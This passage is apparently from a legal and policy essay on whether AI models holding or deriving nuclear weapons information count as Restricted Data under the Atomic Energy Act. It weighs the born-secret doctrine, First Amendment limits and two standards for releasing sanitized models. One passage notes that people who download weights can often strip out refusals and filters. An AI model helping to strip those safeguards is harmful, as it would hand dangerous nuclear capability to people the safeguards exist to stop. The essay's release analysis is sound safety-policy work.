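Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the born-secret doctrine could apply to AI models much as the government applied it to Howard Morland's article. They think a model that outputs instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, and they see a "high chance" of liability even if the model synthesized the instructions from public sources. If they are right, releasing a public-only twin could be as unlawful as releasing a sanitized model that still contained classified knowledge.

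One view is that open weights, which anyone can download, may be secret from the moment of training if nuclear information is embedded in them and the public can retrieve it. For a closed model, which people use through the developer's service, perhaps only the outputs would be secret, because the developer can filter them.

This is a sensible account of the risk, since nobody can recall weights after releasing them, but it doesn't fit the law well. Restricted Data is secret because of its content, and a filter limits access to that content without changing it, as a safe does for classified papers. It would be more consistent to say that both sets of weights are Restricted Data if either is, and that the developer of the closed model has not yet communicated them to anyone.

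Zhang and Henderson also suggest that only the weights attributable to the nuclear information might be secret. This would help a developer who could separate those weights from the rest, but models usually use the same weights for many purposes.

If a twin holds only public facts, the secret may not exist until the twin writes it down. A library of physics books is not Restricted Data merely because a good reader could derive a secret from it, and by that comparison the twin's weights would not be Restricted Data either. The comparison is weaker if training has already combined the clues, as it did for the model that learned to name unlabelled cities from their distances to other cities. Someone could then retrieve the secret directly, much as if the twin had read it.

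### The 1979 ruling and the need for harm

Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that the *Progressive* ruling is not binding, and no higher court reviewed it. The ruling is a good guide to what the government might argue about a model, but it is weak evidence of how a higher court would decide.

As in 1979, the government would also have to meet the harm requirement in section 2274 of the U.S. Code by showing either intent or "reason to believe". The maximum penalty is life imprisonment for intent and ten years for "reason to believe".

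Zhang and Henderson think the government could meet this requirement fairly easily. As they read the 1979 opinion, once Judge Warren found the material potentially injurious, he assumed the magazine had the required reason to believe. They add that developers have often warned about the dangers of their own models, and quote a 2024 statement by Anthropic that the industry was getting closer to real nuclear, chemical and biological risks.

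I doubt that a general warning would be enough, because the warning in the 1979 case was specific. Officials had told the magazine that a particular article contained Restricted Data, and its editors still meant to print it. A developer who says that future models may be dangerous hasn't been told that any particular answer contains such data. A developer whom the Energy Department had warned about a specific model would be much closer to the editors' position. If general warnings did count, developers who tested their models and published their concerns would run a greater legal risk than those who did no testing.

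The requirement of harm gives a weapons laboratory little protection, because a separate offence applies to insiders, including present and former government employees, contractors and licensees. Under Section 2277 of the U.S. Code, they commit an offence if they knowingly communicate Restricted Data and have reason to believe both that it is Restricted Data and that the recipient is not authorized to receive it. Prosecutors need not show any expected harm, though the maximum penalty is a $12,500 fine.

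The reviewer's findings could therefore affect the laboratory's liability. If the laboratory released a sanitized model after a reviewer had found weapons data in it, its staff could hardly claim ignorance. The same might apply to releasing a twin if cleared graders had recognised one of its answers as Restricted Data, even though the twin had learned only from public text.

### Free speech and enforcement

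No direct reply to Zhang and Henderson from 2025 or 2026 has come to light, but Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to produce, because the model amplifies human speech and readers have a right to receive it. They doubt that it protects weights, which they compare to object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. In *Bernstein*, a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court declined to treat object code as protected speech, though that decision is not binding either.

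They also distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. If the government forbids private researchers to publish, courts will presume the ban unconstitutional unless it prevents a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think courts would probably uphold a licensing scheme for releasing models if Congress authorized it. If they are right, there is a strong constitutional objection to treating a model's answers as Restricted Data, but only a weak one to treating open weights that way. That supports Zhang and Henderson's argument about open models.

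This dispute matters less for a government laboratory's sanitized model, because officials who decline to release the government's own file are not silencing a private speaker. The constitutional questions would matter more if a company owned the model and had trained it on classified data under contract, or if officials tried to block a private twin.

Courts may not settle any of this soon. Mark and Scher report that prosecutions over Restricted Data are rare, partly because a trial can reveal more secrets. They cite the 2008 arrest of Ben-Ami Kadish, whom prosecutors charged with espionage rather than under the Atomic Energy Act, although the documents included Restricted Data on nuclear weapons. A trial over a model's answer would have the same drawback, since proving that the answer was Restricted Data would draw attention to it.

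Zhang and Henderson wanted the government to set clear thresholds and give smaller developers, as well as the largest ones, a way to have their models evaluated. The nearest recent step is a June order concerning cybersecurity. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), it directed agencies to set up voluntary reviews in which developers give the government access to leading models 30 days before anyone else gets them, and to develop a classified process for deciding which models qualify. Officials cannot use the order to make such reviews mandatory, but the Atomic Energy Act is a separate law and still applies.

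### Requiring no classified residue

No public rule sets out when a laboratory may release a sanitized model, so a reviewer would have to choose a standard. One option is to require that no classified residue remain, which is close to how the government treats paper records. The U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* requires the Energy Department to check documents containing national security information for Restricted Data before it releases them. The U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions* also required a plan to keep agencies from accidentally releasing Restricted Data when they automatically declassify old records.

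The main advantage of this standard is that the reviewer does not have to predict how an adversary would use the model or what other models can do. A secret counts against release even if nobody thought to test for it, or if it looks harmless today but might reveal more when combined with other information later. For national security information, the standard also follows the law fairly closely, because a model with no residue has no classified information to reproduce.

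Nobody can read a model's weights the way a person can read every page of a document. In practice the standard becomes "no residue detected", which a laboratory could meet by running weak tests. The reviewer should at least insist on tests that found traces in the model before it was sanitized. Even perfect removal would not satisfy the law on Restricted Data if the model could still derive a secret from public text.

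### Requiring no more capability than public models

The other option is to require that the model be no more capable on sensitive subjects than models the public can already use. The argument is that release does little harm if an adversary could get the same help elsewhere. A reviewer can also measure whether a model meets this standard, which resembles the official criterion of whether publication would significantly assist a potential adversary.

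The reviewer must compare the nuclear-trained model with models that the public can obtain. A laboratory's own twin is not one of these, and it may outperform them all if the laboratory trained it on a large, well-chosen collection of nuclear papers. The reviewer should also test the models without refusals or filters, because users who download weights can often remove these.

A model passes only if the upper end of the interval for its lead is within a limit the reviewer set in advance. Failing to find a difference is not enough. In the earlier example with five twins, the sanitized model led by 5 points after the adjustment for public questions, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 9.8 points. If public models had given the same results and the limit were 5 points, the model would fail, because its true lead could be nearly 10 points. A laboratory that ran fewer comparisons would get a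 wider interval and find it harder to pass, which gives laboratories a good reason to run more.

The public baseline for this standard changes over time, so a model that fails this year might pass in two years with nothing removed. An answer can also remain classified after public models learn to give it. A laboratory that relied on this standard alone could release a model that it knew contained Restricted Data.

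### Where the two standards disagree

| Case | No classified residue | No more capable than public models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model keeps a harmless code name but has no other advantage | Fails | Passes |
| The model has no residue, and both it and its twin do better than any public model | Passes | Fails |
| The model has no residue, and it, its twin and public models are all dangerous | Passes | Passes |

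The argument for judging a model by its capability is strongest when the classified information it retains is harmless. If a model retains only the code name of a cancelled warehouse, refusing release gives up a useful tool to protect a word that helps nobody. The reviewer still needs a reason to believe that nothing else survived. The code name may also convince users that the model was trained on classified files, making its correct guesses on other subjects more valuable to them. One reasonable response is for officials to decide whether the code name still needs protection, and for the reviewer to search harder for related facts before accepting the model.

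The no-residue standard is harder to defend if the twin itself is dangerous. Suppose the twin can work out sensitive answers that no public model can, and the sanitized model does exactly as well. The sanitizing may have been perfect, but releasing the model would still give adversaries something new. A reviewer concerned only with classified training would approve the release, and by the same reasoning would approve releasing the twin.

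If public models are already as dangerous as the sanitized model, it passes under both standards, and each developer can justify its release by pointing to the others. Another capable model may still add risk, for example if the existing ones are closed, so their developers can refuse dangerous requests, and the new one is open. A reviewer who cares about this needs a fixed limit on what any released model may do, in addition to the two comparisons.

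The decision to release a model can also depend on the form of release. A laboratory could let outsiders query the model on the laboratory's own computers, limit what they ask, and withdraw access if somebody finds a secret. This may be a reasonable compromise when the remaining doubt is small. It is less useful when the laboratory already knows that the model can give a dangerous answer, because withdrawing access does not take back an answer a user has already received.
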